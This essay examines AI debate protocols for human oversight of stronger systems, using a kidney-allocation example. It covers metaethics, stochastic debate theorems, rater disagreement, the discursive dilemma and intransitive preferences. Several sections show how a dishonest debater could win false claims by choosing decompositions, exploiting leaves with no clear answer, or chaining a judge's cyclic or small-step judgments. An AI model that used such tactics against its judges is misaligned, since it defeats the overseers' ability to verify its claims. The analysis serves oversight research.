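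For a single judge, idealisation gives soundness a fairly clear meaning. Let H be the judge as she is, and H′ the same judge if she were informed and impartial. The protocol requires H to agree with H′ on the leaves she judges. Suppose she rejects age as a ground because she imagines that patients over 65 who miss a transplant die within weeks. If most of them would live for years on dialysis, and she would change her mind on learning this, then her "no" was a mistake, even if no moral fact exists apart from what judges would say. Whether H agrees with H′ is largely a question of psychology, which makes premise 6 less mysterious than it is under detection. Debate might help make the premise true, since an honest debater can tell her about dialysis.

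### Why prefer the improved judge?

David Enoch challenged idealisation in "Why Idealize?" (2005), which Sobel (2009) summarises and tries to answer in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. Enoch argues that it makes sense to keep a watch's battery charged because the watch is supposed to track a time that does not depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, even with a flat battery. Similarly, it makes sense to inform a judge if her answers track an independent truth. If her answers create the truth, it is unclear why her informed answers should do so any better than her uninformed ones. Enoch suspects that idealisers start from actual responses, notice that some look wrong, and patch the theory until it gives the answers they want. He makes an exception for theorists who admit that they are revising our ordinary idea of value.

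Sobel answers with a test of which flavour of ice cream a person likes best. A careful tester has her rinse her mouth between samples and changes the order in which she tastes them, so that she knows what each flavour is really like. He isn't rigging the result, because he does this without knowing which flavour ought to win. Similarly, someone who wants a thing under a false impression of it does not quite want that thing, and information corrects the impression. The idealised judge has an independent fact to get right, but it is a non-moral fact about what the options are like.

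Sobel limits his defence to well-being, meaning what is good for a particular person. His argument suits the leaf about whether a year on dialysis counts for as much as a year with a working kidney, because a judge who knows nothing of dialysis is like someone choosing between flavours she hasn't tried. It helps much less with (b), because it gives a reason to inform the judge but not to make her impartial. A patient of 30 might understand perfectly what waiting is like for a man of 70 and still want the young to go first.

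Ben-Moshe looks for the missing reason in Adam Smith. Smith thought that people learn to see themselves through the eyes of those who judge them, then notice that these judges are often ill-informed or have a stake in the matter. Because people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, they come to imagine a fair and well-informed bystander and judge themselves by that bystander's reactions. On this view, impartiality grows out of something people already care about. This answers Enoch only if they care enough about deserving praise, since someone content with undeserved praise has no reason to consult the bystander. Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel and stood by his challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

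### Could anyone be fully informed?

Another objection is that the ideal judge could not exist. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) called the full-information approach unworkable, although Sobel defended idealisation in 2009. In one of his examples, a judge must know what each of her possible first kisses would be like. She could not find out by trying them, because after one of them she would already have been kissed. Dialysis raises the same problem, since nobody can experience kidney failure for the first time at both 30 and 70. According to a reconstruction of Sobel's argument in *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion, the judge could have her memory wiped after each trial, but then she might contradict herself from one trial to the next.

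In a 1995 paper, Connie Rosati argued that there is a more basic problem than the order of experiences. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, illustrates her argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating each life takes a different kind of person. To appreciate both, someone would have to change so completely that she would have no settled character from which to prefer either. Rosati also asked why an actual person should care what her informed self wants. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because her informed self is obsessed with chocolate.

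Peter Railton's version of idealisation tries to meet this last worry by appealing to what a person's informed self would want for his actual self, who may be very different. An uneducated labourer's informed self might love proving theorems without wanting the labourer to prove them. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that this works only if the informed self wishes the actual one well. But to wish someone well is to want what is good for him, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

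Norlin answers the objection that such a judge is impossible by requiring only that she know as much as she is capable of knowing. This weaker standard is probably the best option for a protocol, because an actual judge could come close to meeting it. But it makes the truth depend on her limitations. If she could never grasp what old age is like, her failure to grasp it would not count as an error.

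One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggests dropping the requirement that the ideal judge never err. But if she can be wrong about which life is better, something other than her answer must make it better, and the theory has become one in which she detects the better life. Another participant proposes that some lives cannot be compared. That may well be true, but the oracle must still answer yes or no. A debater with a weak case could steer the argument towards a leaf that depends on such a comparison, where neither answer is wrong and he has some chance of getting the one he needs.

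### Decisions that bind

Suppose the law gives the decision about kidneys to an elected health board, and the board votes 6 to 5 to let age count. On the authority account, this settles (b). The answer binds, as a court's ruling does, because a legitimate body reached it by a proper procedure. A protocol is sound if its verdicts match what the board decided. Errors are still possible, but they are easy to understand. Somebody might misreport the vote, too few members might be present, or the board might refuse to hear older patients whom it has a legal duty to hear. People can check all of this in the records, so authority is the easiest of the four accounts to apply.

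Authority fits badly, however, with how Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect to use debate, where predictions replace people's answers once training is over. An accurate prediction would do as well as an answer under idealisation, but not under authority, because even a perfect prediction of how a court would rule is not a ruling. The board would have to answer the leaves itself or formally adopt the system's answers as its own. The signed oracle that Chiesa and colleagues described looks better under authority, because although a signature proves only who gave an answer, that is most of what anyone needs to know.

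One objection is that legitimate bodies get things wrong. A fair trial can convict an innocent person, and a board that follows every rule can still adopt a cruel policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato's Socrates held that justice is a standard for judging human institutions, so it cannot be something they invent. The *Euthyphro* question here is whether the policy is just because the board chose it, or the board chose it because it is just.

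Defenders of authority can answer that they never claimed the board was right. The five outvoted members can accept that age now counts in this region while thinking that it shouldn't. People who will never agree about (b) still need a single waiting list, and a fair vote gives them one. This is a good reply, but it narrows what the protocol can certify. A system that has established only that the board decided age may count should not report that age may count. The appeal to procedure also has a limit. Most people would deny that a vote to rank patients by race binds anybody, however properly the board conducted it. If they are right, some standard that the board did not create determines which of its votes have authority.

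### Leaves that state no fact

All four accounts assume that a sentence like "age may count" can be true. Non-cognitivists deny this. In the Internet Encyclopedia's summary, they hold that moral judgments express sentiments, not beliefs, so a moral judgment can no more be true or false than a cheer can. The best-known non-cognitivist theories are forms of expressivism. If expressivism is right, the judge who says "yes" to (b) is expressing her approval of a practice, not reporting a fact.

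Soundness then doesn't constrain the leaf, because no answer to it is false. The protocol can still show that this judge approves of letting age count, which is a fact about her, and that M(H) follows from her approvals. This resembles constitution, except that her approval doesn't make any moral claim true, because on this view there are no moral truths.

The objection that philosophers press hardest against expressivism is the Frege–Geach problem, and it directly affects the aggregator. In the kidney argument, the aggregator is the sentence "if (a), (b) and (c) all hold, the region should adopt the rule". Someone can assert this sentence while thinking that (b) is false, so asserting it does not express approval of age as a ground. Expressivists therefore have to explain what (b) means inside the sentence and, if (b) has no truth value, in what sense the conclusion follows. They usually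 appeal to the coherence of attitudes. A judge who accepts the aggregator and all three parts but rejects the rule has conflicting attitudes, much as if she had made two plans that she could not carry out together. Philosophers still dispute whether this explains everything that logic does.

Expressivists can also account for much of the ordinary talk about error. Blackburn, an expressivist, could say that everybody would have deteriorated because, on his view, to call a moral claim true is largely to endorse it, and he is judging the imagined people by his own standards. An expressivist can likewise say that a judge got (b) wrong. But two people with different standards will then disagree about whether the protocol is sound, and expressivism gives them no neutral way to settle the disagreement.

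Early expressivism also had a problem that matters for debate. If two people agree on every fact and still disagree about age, they seem to have nothing left to argue about, and each can only try to change the other's feelings. It is then hard to say what distinguishes an honest debater from a manipulator.

### An assumption in the research agenda

*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, deals with people who rate the work of AI systems more expert than they are. It assumes that this work has "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even when nobody can see it immediately, and gives the example of consequences that are unambiguously good or bad. This is a safe assumption for computer code, which will eventually run or crash. But in the kidney case, everyone could know all the consequences (500 years of life gained and 100 older patients without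 a transplant) and still disagree about whether they were good.

Idealisation comes closest to supporting the assumption. The ground truth would be what informed and impartial raters would say, which is knowable in theory if such raters are possible and agree with one another. Under detection, there is a truth, but we still need an explanation of how anyone could know it. Constitution goes further than the assumption requires, because raters would know the truth just by answering. Under authority, the only fact is what the board decided, which does not exist before the vote and is not a fact about quality. Expressivists can accept the assumption only by reading "good" as an expression of their own approval.

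The agenda also counts "moral blind spots" among the causes of systematic error in human ratings. A rater with a blind spot fails to see something, so this wording fits detection and idealisation but rules out simple constitution. The wording also fits poorly with authority. AISI remarks that representative democracy can be seen as a special case of weaker supervisors aligning a stronger system. This treats voters as raters, whose choices may or may not produce good results. On the authority account, an election also gives the winner the right to decide, even when the voters have chosen badly.

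Many discussions of AI safety start from a more practical worry. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that overseeing systems smarter than ourselves is difficult because we have no way to obtain ground truth. Better tools and more expert help might make ground truth easier to obtain for code or medical statistics, but they would help with (b) only if it has a correct answer that does not depend on who is asked.

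## What happens when people disagree about values?

In the debate over a million kidney decisions, the judge always gave the same answer to the same question. That is a poor description of leaf (b), whether a patient may rank lower because of age, if the protocol draws its judges from a pool of raters, because some will say yes and others no. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a second theorem for such cases, in which each question has a probability of getting a yes and the debaters argue over the probabilities.

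### Arguing over percentages

An oracle of this kind is *stochastic*, meaning its answers vary by chance. If three-quarters of the raters would say yes to (b), a rater picked at random says yes with probability 0.75. M's output then varies by chance too. Under the theorem, a claim counts as true if M outputs yes more than two-thirds of the time and as false if M outputs yes less than one-third of the time. The theorem doesn't cover claims in between.

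Alice works through M one question at a time, stating for each the probability that a rater would say yes. The debaters then use that probability to draw an answer at random. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.81 and 0.47 give 0.28. The answer is yes if the result is no more than Alice's stated probability. The numbers come from isolated copies of the two systems, so neither can pick its number after seeing the other's. M then continues from that answer.

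Bob may stop the debate at any question where he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The verifier then asks many raters that one question, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her probability. If Bob never stops the debate, the verdict is M's final output.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because she estimates a three-quarters probability that a rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them find the flaw. She would lose if all of them found it, because she predicted that only about three-quarters would.

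Bob can only catch errors big enough to measure, so a dishonest Alice could misstate each of a million probabilities by an undetectable amount, and the errors might add up to a different verdict. The theorem therefore applies only when small errors cannot change M's output much. M is *K-Lipschitz* if shifting the probability of a yes by at most δ on every question shifts M's own probability of saying yes by at most K times δ. If M puts one question to one rater and copies the answer, K is 1. If M asks three questions and says yes only when all three answers are yes, K is 3.

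For the kidney tally, K is much larger. Suppose 1% of raters would call any given decision unfair. The expected tally over a million decisions is then 10,000, exactly the limit, and chance moves the actual tally by about 100 either way. If the share rises to 1.01%, the expected tally rises by 100, and the chance of staying within the limit falls from about 50% to about 16%. A change of 0.0001 in the share has changed that chance by 0.34, so K is at least 3,400. The verifier's work grows with K², so the debate saves her work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 1,000 for a million steps.

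When M is K-Lipschitz, the protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, meaning that a true claim wins at least 60% of the time if Alice defends it honestly, and a false one wins at most 40% of the time if Bob attacks it honestly. But if one debate gives the right verdict 60% of the time, the majority verdict of 101 debates is right about 98% of the time.

### Twenty million ratings of one leaf

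When Bob objects, the verifier needs 192 × d² × ln 100 ratings of a single leaf, where d = 150K. For K = 1, this comes to 192 × 22,500 × 4.6, or about 20 million ratings.

The number of raters is so large because the verifier has to measure a very small difference. The proof allows undetected errors to change M's chance of outputting yes by at most 1/150. To stay safely within that limit, the verifier rejects Alice's figure if it differs from the raters' share by 1/600 or more, a sixth of a percentage point. For this test to be reliable, the share in her sample should be within 1/1,200 of the share in the whole pool. By the Chernoff bound, a standard result, the share in a sample of r raters differs from the pool's share by s or more with probability below 2e^(−s²r/3). With s = 1/1,200 and 20 million raters, that probability is below 1 in 50.

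An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The verifier needs a result about 36 times more precise, and since precision grows only with the square root of the sample, she needs over a thousand times as many people. An exact calculation would reduce the formula's 20 million ratings to perhaps 1.5 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues seem to have chosen the constants to keep the proof simple, and the version they checked in Lean uses different ones. But the growth with K² is part of the theorem itself, and at K = 20 the formula calls for eight billion ratings, about one for every person alive.

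Alice has the harder task because she must predict the probability for every question to within a twelfth of a percentage point. She would need to know almost exactly how many people hold each view about age and kidneys.

### What a 75/25 split can mean

Suppose Alice states 0.75 for (b), and three-quarters of the raters' answers are yes. Every rater might be unsure and say yes three times out of four. Or three-quarters of them could firmly believe that age may count, and the rest that it may not. Or they might all hold the same view but read the question differently. Some take "because of age" to mean "because an older patient will probably get fewer years from the kidney", and say yes, while others take it to mean "because the old matter less", and say no.

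Scatter, division and ambiguity all produce a yes with probability 0.75, so the debate runs the same way and ends in the same verdict. Yet they call for different responses. Asking more raters will help if they are unsure about something that has an answer, but if they are divided, it only measures the division more precisely. If the question is ambiguous, somebody should rewrite it. *Judgment Sieve* (2023), which treats ambiguity and disagreement as separate sources of uncertainty in group judgments, warns that rewriting has limits, because even experts struggle to write guidelines that cover every case, and guidelines become outdated as social norms shift.

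Asking the same raters a question twice would show whether they are individually unsure or firmly divided. If answers split 75/25 because each rater is unsure, raters would match their own earlier answers 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), as often as two different raters would match. If the split is between firm raters, they would always match themselves, but two picked at random would still match only 62.5% of the time. The theorem doesn't use this difference. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) states that the model treats responses as independent, even when the question is the same. The model does not record who gave which answer.

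*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 22,000 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, on whether to release a defendant without cash bail. The same magistrate decided similar cases alike 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time, close to what guessing would produce. The disagreement therefore looks more like consistent differences between magistrates than random variation. For example, simple models of two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of the cases where the defendant was 24 or younger, so these two seem to treat young defendants in opposite ways. The 76% figure probably overstates how consistent each magistrate is, because the analysis excluded the roughly 18% of decisions that no simple model could reproduce.

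However, repeating a question would not reveal that it is ambiguous. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examine the ratings that companies use to train language models. They point out that a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent answers, and so will one who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". These raters seem to disagree about values, but they are only interpreting the word differently. Detecting this takes other methods, such as interviewing raters about how they understood the question. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe *non-attitudes*, the answers of people who have no opinion but reply anyway to be cooperative. These answers vary, but not around a true answer or a settled view.

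### How much do raters disagree?

In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people read the same 100 dilemmas, with the consequences written out, and answered several questions about each. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on which action was preferable was 0.32 and 0.36 in two sets of ratings, while their agreement on what was best for the person described was 0.92. Carelessness can't explain the gap, because careless readers would have disagreed about both questions.

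The kidney leaves may well divide in the same way. Raters could largely agree on whether a year on dialysis counts for as much as a year with a working kidney, since that is mostly a question about what is good for a patient. Leaf (b) is about what is fair between patients. But there were only three raters, and the written consequences may have made it obvious what was good for the person.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) used people's answers to 14 choices between two patients for a kidney, who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. Most people favoured the younger patient and the lighter drinker, but 17.31% of all answers went against the majority. This rate is fairly low, partly because nine of the 14 choices varied only one attribute, whereas real patients differ in many ways at once.

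The same study bears on whether Alice could predict the split. Eight language models from 2024 and 2025 answered the 14 questions 60 times each, and they picked the less popular patient in only 0.24% to 6.19% of their answers. The models were making their own choices rather than predicting people's, and newer models may do better. Training them on a small number of human decisions brought them closer to the human pattern, but not all the way. A debater that assumed people's choices were as uniform as its own would state 0.99 where the correct figure was 0.83, and would lose.

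People disagree more on some questions than others. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ratings varied most for requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm. The set deliberately over-represents borderline requests, so the results don't show how common disagreement is.

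Li, Mire and colleagues found that raters who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher scores, and more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. But features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in scores, while the raters' measured traits explained only 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed the traits to interact. The remaining variation could be random, or it could come from differences among raters that nobody measured.

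Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed these ratings and found that the raters' inconsistency does not average out. Raters who scored similar requests inconsistently gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on average, than consistent raters did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. So even the part of a 75/25 split that comes from inconsistency can bias the result, and a larger sample would not correct it.

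Differences between countries account for only some of the division. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, several replies to everyday chatbot requests. The replies differed in whether they leaned traditional or secular, or in whether they stressed security or self-expression. In every country, substantial numbers of people preferred each kind. The 21 language models in the study, answering in English, covered only 41% of the human preferences. This matters for debate because raters can only choose between the positions the debaters present. If both debaters are copies of one model, a view that many people hold may never come up.

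### Can a majority find the right answer?

One response to a 75/25 split is to go with the majority. The classic defence is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem concerns a majority vote between two options and makes simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

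If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time with three voters, about 75% with 11, and about 98% with 101. (This is the same calculation as for 101 repeated debates.) If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of 101 voters is wrong about 98% of the time.

Moral questions cast doubt on every assumption except that there are two options to choose between. The most basic assumption is that there is a right answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* calls the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. If moral facts exist and judges detect them, (b) satisfies this assumption. If the right answer is what informed and impartial judges would say, (b) satisfies it only if those judges would agree. If a judge's answer merely expresses her approval, there is no right answer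 for the majority to reach.

The competence assumption requires each voter to be right more than half the time. We can test this for factual questions on cases where we know the answer, but we can't test it for questions of value. A society that shares a prejudice against the old would be like a group whose members are each right 40% of the time, and would produce large, confident majorities for the wrong answer.

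Independence fails even in ordinary courtrooms. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's assumption requires jurors' votes to be linked only through the true state of the world. Usually the votes are also linked through a shared body of evidence, which can mislead every juror at once. In a debate, all the raters read what the same two debaters wrote. They may also share a language, schooling or religion, which matters more for (b) than for a question about fingerprints.

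When advisers all agree, their votes alone don't show whether they are right, and even a small correlation between their errors makes it much more likely that they are all wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66.

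Some of Condorcet's result holds under more defensible premises. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that real voters "notoriously" violate independence, and they proved a theorem from such premises in which large groups are better than small ones but still fallible. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that researchers have asked whether AI systems trained on crowdsourced moral judgments could acquire moral expertise in this way. The systems might do so if (b) has a right answer and most people are slightly better than chance at finding it, though shared errors would limit how reliable they could become. But a 75/25 split is not evidence that either condition holds.

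### Two majorities for the reasons, none for the rule

Now suppose nobody cares about moral truth and the region just wants to do what most people think is right. A protocol that splits claims into parts can still go wrong. Suppose the medical facts in (a) are settled, and three judges, Dana, Eli and Fay, consider whether age may count (b) and whether the gain outweighs the loss (c). All three accept that the region should adopt the rule if and only if the answer to both questions is yes.

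| Judge | (b) Age may count | (c) Gain outweighs loss | Adopt the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eli | Yes | No | No |
| Fay | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Eli accepts considering age, but he thinks gaining 500 years of life doesn't justify losing 100 transplants. Fay thinks it does in principle, but objects to anyone choosing patients by age. Each judge is consistent. If the judges vote on the leaves, both pass by two to one and the aggregator returns "adopt", but if they vote on the rule itself, two of the three reject it.

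This is the *discursive dilemma*. In the standard version, set out in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), three judges decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether she is therefore liable. Legal scholars noticed the problem in the 1980s, and Christian List and Philip Pettit treated it mathematically in 2002. According to *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014), they showed that no procedure satisfying certain natural conditions can avoid this kind of paradox. Roughly, the procedure must accept any consistent set of views, count all judges equally, treat all propositions alike, and always return a complete and consistent set of answers.

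The dilemma undermines an assumption of the debate theorems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues require the aggregator to return the correct answer to the whole claim whenever it receives the correct answers to the parts. If "correct" means "what most raters say", then "and" fails this requirement here, although every rater accepts it. Since Alice chooses the decomposition, she can win the debate for a rule that most raters reject. Bob has two ways to respond. He can contest a leaf, but both leaves are correct by this definition. Or he can object that the decomposition is too sensitive to small errors in its parts. That objection is unlikely to succeed, because by Li and colleagues' measure, an "and" of two parts is less sensitive than the paper's example of a reasonable decomposition, a vote won by two-thirds.

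The stochastic protocol has a similar problem. Each leaf gets a yes with probability 2/3, and the protocol draws the answers independently, so M adopts the rule with probability 4/9, although only one judge in three supports it. In effect, M combines one person's answer about (b) with another's answer about (c), and the result may be an opinion that neither holds. The probability of 4/9 also lies between one-third and two-thirds, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

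As an argument gains value-laden leaves, the share of people who accept all of them can fall. Suppose an argument has ten such leaves and 90% of people accept each one. If objections to different leaves are independent, only 35% of people accept all ten. If the same 10% object every time, 90% accept all ten. The percentages for individual leaves therefore don't determine how many people accept them all.

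A related problem arises when people rank options. Suppose the region is choosing between waiting time, age and a lottery as the basis for allocation. Dana ranks them in that order, Eli prefers age, then the lottery, then waiting time, and Fay prefers the lottery, then waiting time, then age. Majorities then prefer waiting time to age, age to the lottery, and the lottery to waiting time. A protocol that compares two options and then compares the winner with the third can select any of the three, depending on which pair it compares first. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) treats this cycle and the dilemma over reasons as instances of one problem.

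Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem generalises the point. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options only by how people rank those two, and letting nobody dictate the result. The theorem concerns rankings, so it doesn't directly apply to a single yes-or-no leaf. It also doesn't apply if people give scores that can be compared between them, but then somebody has to establish that Dana's 70 means the same as Eli's.

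### Whose answers, and at which level?

One repair is to give each person her own oracle. Alice and Bob would hold one debate before Dana, using her views on both leaves, another before Eli and another before Fay. The verdicts would be yes, no and no, so a vote on them would reject the rule, as most of the judges do. This also takes far fewer questions than the stochastic protocol. If each person's answers are fixed, a debate needs to ask her only one question, so asking 1,000 people one question each would show how the public divides on the whole rule to within about three percentage points.

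Relying on each person's own verdict requires debaters who can predict individuals as well as crowds. Li, Mire and colleagues found that tailoring safety models to individual raters made their predictions considerably better, but left much room for improvement. Each person's answers also need to be stable, which is far from certain. And the region may reject a rule even though majorities accept every reason for it, which would be hard to explain to the patients. Personal verdicts may be enough for a chatbot's tone, but somebody still has to combine them for a waiting list that everybody shares.

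Another suggestion is to report the distribution without declaring a winner. "Three-quarters of raters think that age may count" is a factual claim, and the stochastic protocol is well suited to checking it. But support for the rule can't be calculated from support for its parts. If two-thirds of people accept (b) and two-thirds accept (c), the share who accept both could be anything from one-third to two-thirds. The report would therefore need to track each rater's answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for releasing these instead of an average, though mainly so that researchers can study why people disagree. Even with a perfect report, the region would still have to make its decision.

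The protocol could accept only leaves on which nearly everyone agrees, which would work for many easy questions. But the threshold would have to be very high. If an argument has ten leaves, each accepted by 95% of people, and objections to different leaves are independent, only about 60% of people accept the whole argument. People may also agree that children should have priority for quite different reasons, and breaking the claim into those reasons would destroy the agreement. On contested rules such as the one about age, the protocol would return no verdict, and the region would keep allocating kidneys by waiting time. That is also a decision about values, and Dana could reasonably complain that nobody had argued for it.

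The remaining option is to fix whose judgment counts. If an elected health board or a chosen panel supplies the answers, M(H) has a definite meaning, and disagreement outside the panel no longer affects the verdict. The verdict then depends largely on who is on the panel. In Harris County, a defendant's release depended heavily on which magistrate heard the case, and the PluriHarms ratings varied with education and politics. A natural choice is a panel that mirrors the population, but that could mean the region's voters, its taxpayers or its kidney patients, and these groups may well differ on (b).

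Disagreement also raises a question of legitimacy. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises an article in which the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and giving an AI system a written constitution all fall short where reasonable people disagree. In their view, these methods neither show that a controversial answer is right nor give anybody the standing to impose it. An elected board has a better claim to that standing than a pool of paid raters. But a board can split just as Dana, Eli and Fay did, so before any debater proposes a decomposition, it would have to decide whether its members vote on the leaves or on the rule.

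## What happens when one person's value judgments conflict?

One person's judgments can also conflict, so a region that avoids the trouble with majorities by letting one judge answer every leaf may still get answers that don't fit together. Suppose a judge, Grace, compares three ways of allocating the 1,000 kidneys. "Benefit" gives them to the patients who would gain the most years of life, "queue" to those who have waited longest, and "urgency" to the sickest. She scores each policy out of ten on three things she cares about.

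| | Benefit | Queue | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness to people who have waited | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Deaths avoided on the waiting list | 6 | 5 | 9 |

Grace thinks one policy is better than another if it does better on at least two of life-years, deaths and fairness. She therefore ranks benefit above queue (on life-years and deaths), queue above urgency (on life-years and fairness), and urgency above benefit (on fairness and deaths). Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle when voters disagree, but this one arises within a single person's judgments. Muñoz's *Sources of Transitivity* gives a similar example, in which someone compares three philosophers by depth, elegance and funniness. Such judgments violate *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

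### Winning on both sides

Alice claims that benefit is better than urgency. She splits this into two sub-claims, that benefit is better than queue and that queue is better than urgency, and uses transitivity as her aggregator. Whichever sub-claim Bob disputes, Grace says it is true, and Alice wins. The next day Alice claims that urgency is better than benefit. This claim is small enough to be a leaf, Grace agrees with it, and Alice wins again. Alice can win with all six claims of the form "this policy is better than that one", because Grace confirms three directly and Alice can establish each of the others with a chain of two leaves.

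A step in the soundness proof fails even though nobody has lied and Grace has answered every question the same way each time. Li and colleagues reason that if Alice's main claim is false, at least one of her answers to the sub-claims must be false too, because correct answers would have led the aggregator to the correct conclusion. Bob's task is to find a false one. But if Grace's direct answers are the standard, "benefit is better than urgency" is false and both of its sub-claims are true, so Bob has no false answer to find.

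Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix the procedure M in advance, which guarantees a definite verdict, but the verdict may not be meaningful. If M has Grace compare the two policies directly, urgency wins. If M has her compare each of them with queue instead, benefit wins. A debate would check either procedure correctly.

One could let Bob win by showing that Grace's answers contradict Alice's conclusion. With three policies, he would easily find a contradiction. But the same attack works against all six claims. The protocol would gain soundness but lose completeness, because it would reject all six, including any that are true.

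If the region acted on each verdict, it could keep paying to change policy for ever. Suppose it starts with urgency, and each change costs £1 million. Alice shows that queue is better than urgency, then that benefit is better than queue, then that urgency is better than benefit. After three changes, the region is back to urgency and has spent £3 million. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) uses this *money pump* argument to show that such preferences are irrational.

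Adding up Grace's scores removes the cycle. Queue gets 19, benefit 17 and urgency 16. Muñoz thinks counting the dimensions on which a policy wins is a poor moral principle, because it ignores how much the policy wins by. On this view, Grace was wrong to prefer benefit to queue. But adding the scores assumes that a point for fairness is worth as much as a point for deaths avoided. Grace would have to decide whether it is, and she may find that harder than comparing the policies.

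### Conflicts in the laboratory

People contradict themselves in fairly regular ways. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with similar average payoffs, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. Many people picked the safer bet when choosing, but put a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, using real money, but the reversals persisted.

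In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced about two-thirds of these reversals to people overpricing the riskier bet, and only about a tenth to cyclic preferences like Grace's. Reversals without cycles are still a problem for a protocol, because a debater may be able to choose whether the question at a leaf is "Which policy is better?" or "How many points does each policy deserve?". If Grace answers these inconsistently, the debater can use whichever answer suits him.

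People's value judgments also depend on whether they see the options together. Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the bigger dictionary ($27 against $19), but among people who saw only one, the intact dictionary got the higher offers ($24 against $20). Without a comparison, it is hard to tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but easy to see that a torn cover is a defect.

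"500 life-years gained" is rather like the number of entries, and "turns away older patients" is like the torn cover. A judge who rates the new kidney rule on its own may reject it, then prefer it when she sees it beside the old one. Having the protocol always compare options seems sensible because it gives her more information, and it would prevent Hsee's kind of conflict. It would not prevent Grace's cycle, which arose entirely from side-by-side comparisons.

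### Twenty-five small steps

People might give up some of these judgments once somebody pointed out the conflict, but the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have devised cases where that is much harder to do. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, describes one of Rachels's cases, a series of 26 outcomes from A to Z. A is one year of excruciating agony, B is two years of slightly milder pain, and C is four years of pain slightly milder again. The duration doubles at every step, so Z is more than 33 million years of something like the discomfort of a hangnail.

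To many people a year of torture, A, seems better than B, because B lasts twice as long and hurts almost as much. For the same reason B seems better than C, and so on to Z, which is the pain of a hangnail lasting a very long time. Yet Z seems better than A, because a hangnail doesn't seem as bad as a year of torture, however long it lasts.

Alice can exploit this in a debate. She claims that A is better than Z and splits the claim into "A is better than M" and "M is better than Z". Bob picks one, and Alice splits it again. After at most five rounds they reach a leaf such as "K is better than L", and Grace agrees, as most people would. Grace never has to compare A with Z, the one comparison that would make her doubt the conclusion.

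Temkin's *Rethinking the Good* has an example closer to health policy. Many people think it is worse for fifty people to have a severe psychosis than for practically any number to catch a slight cold. A kidney board might similarly think that preventing one death matters more than sparing any number of patients an extra hour of dialysis. An opponent could try to connect the death to the extra hours through a series of small steps, each making the harm slightly milder and the number of patients much larger.

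Temkin suggests that we might have to give up transitivity. Muñoz explains that on Temkin's Essentially Comparative View, what makes an outcome good or bad can depend on the alternative we compare it with. Duration might matter a lot when we compare A with B but hardly at all when we compare A with Z.
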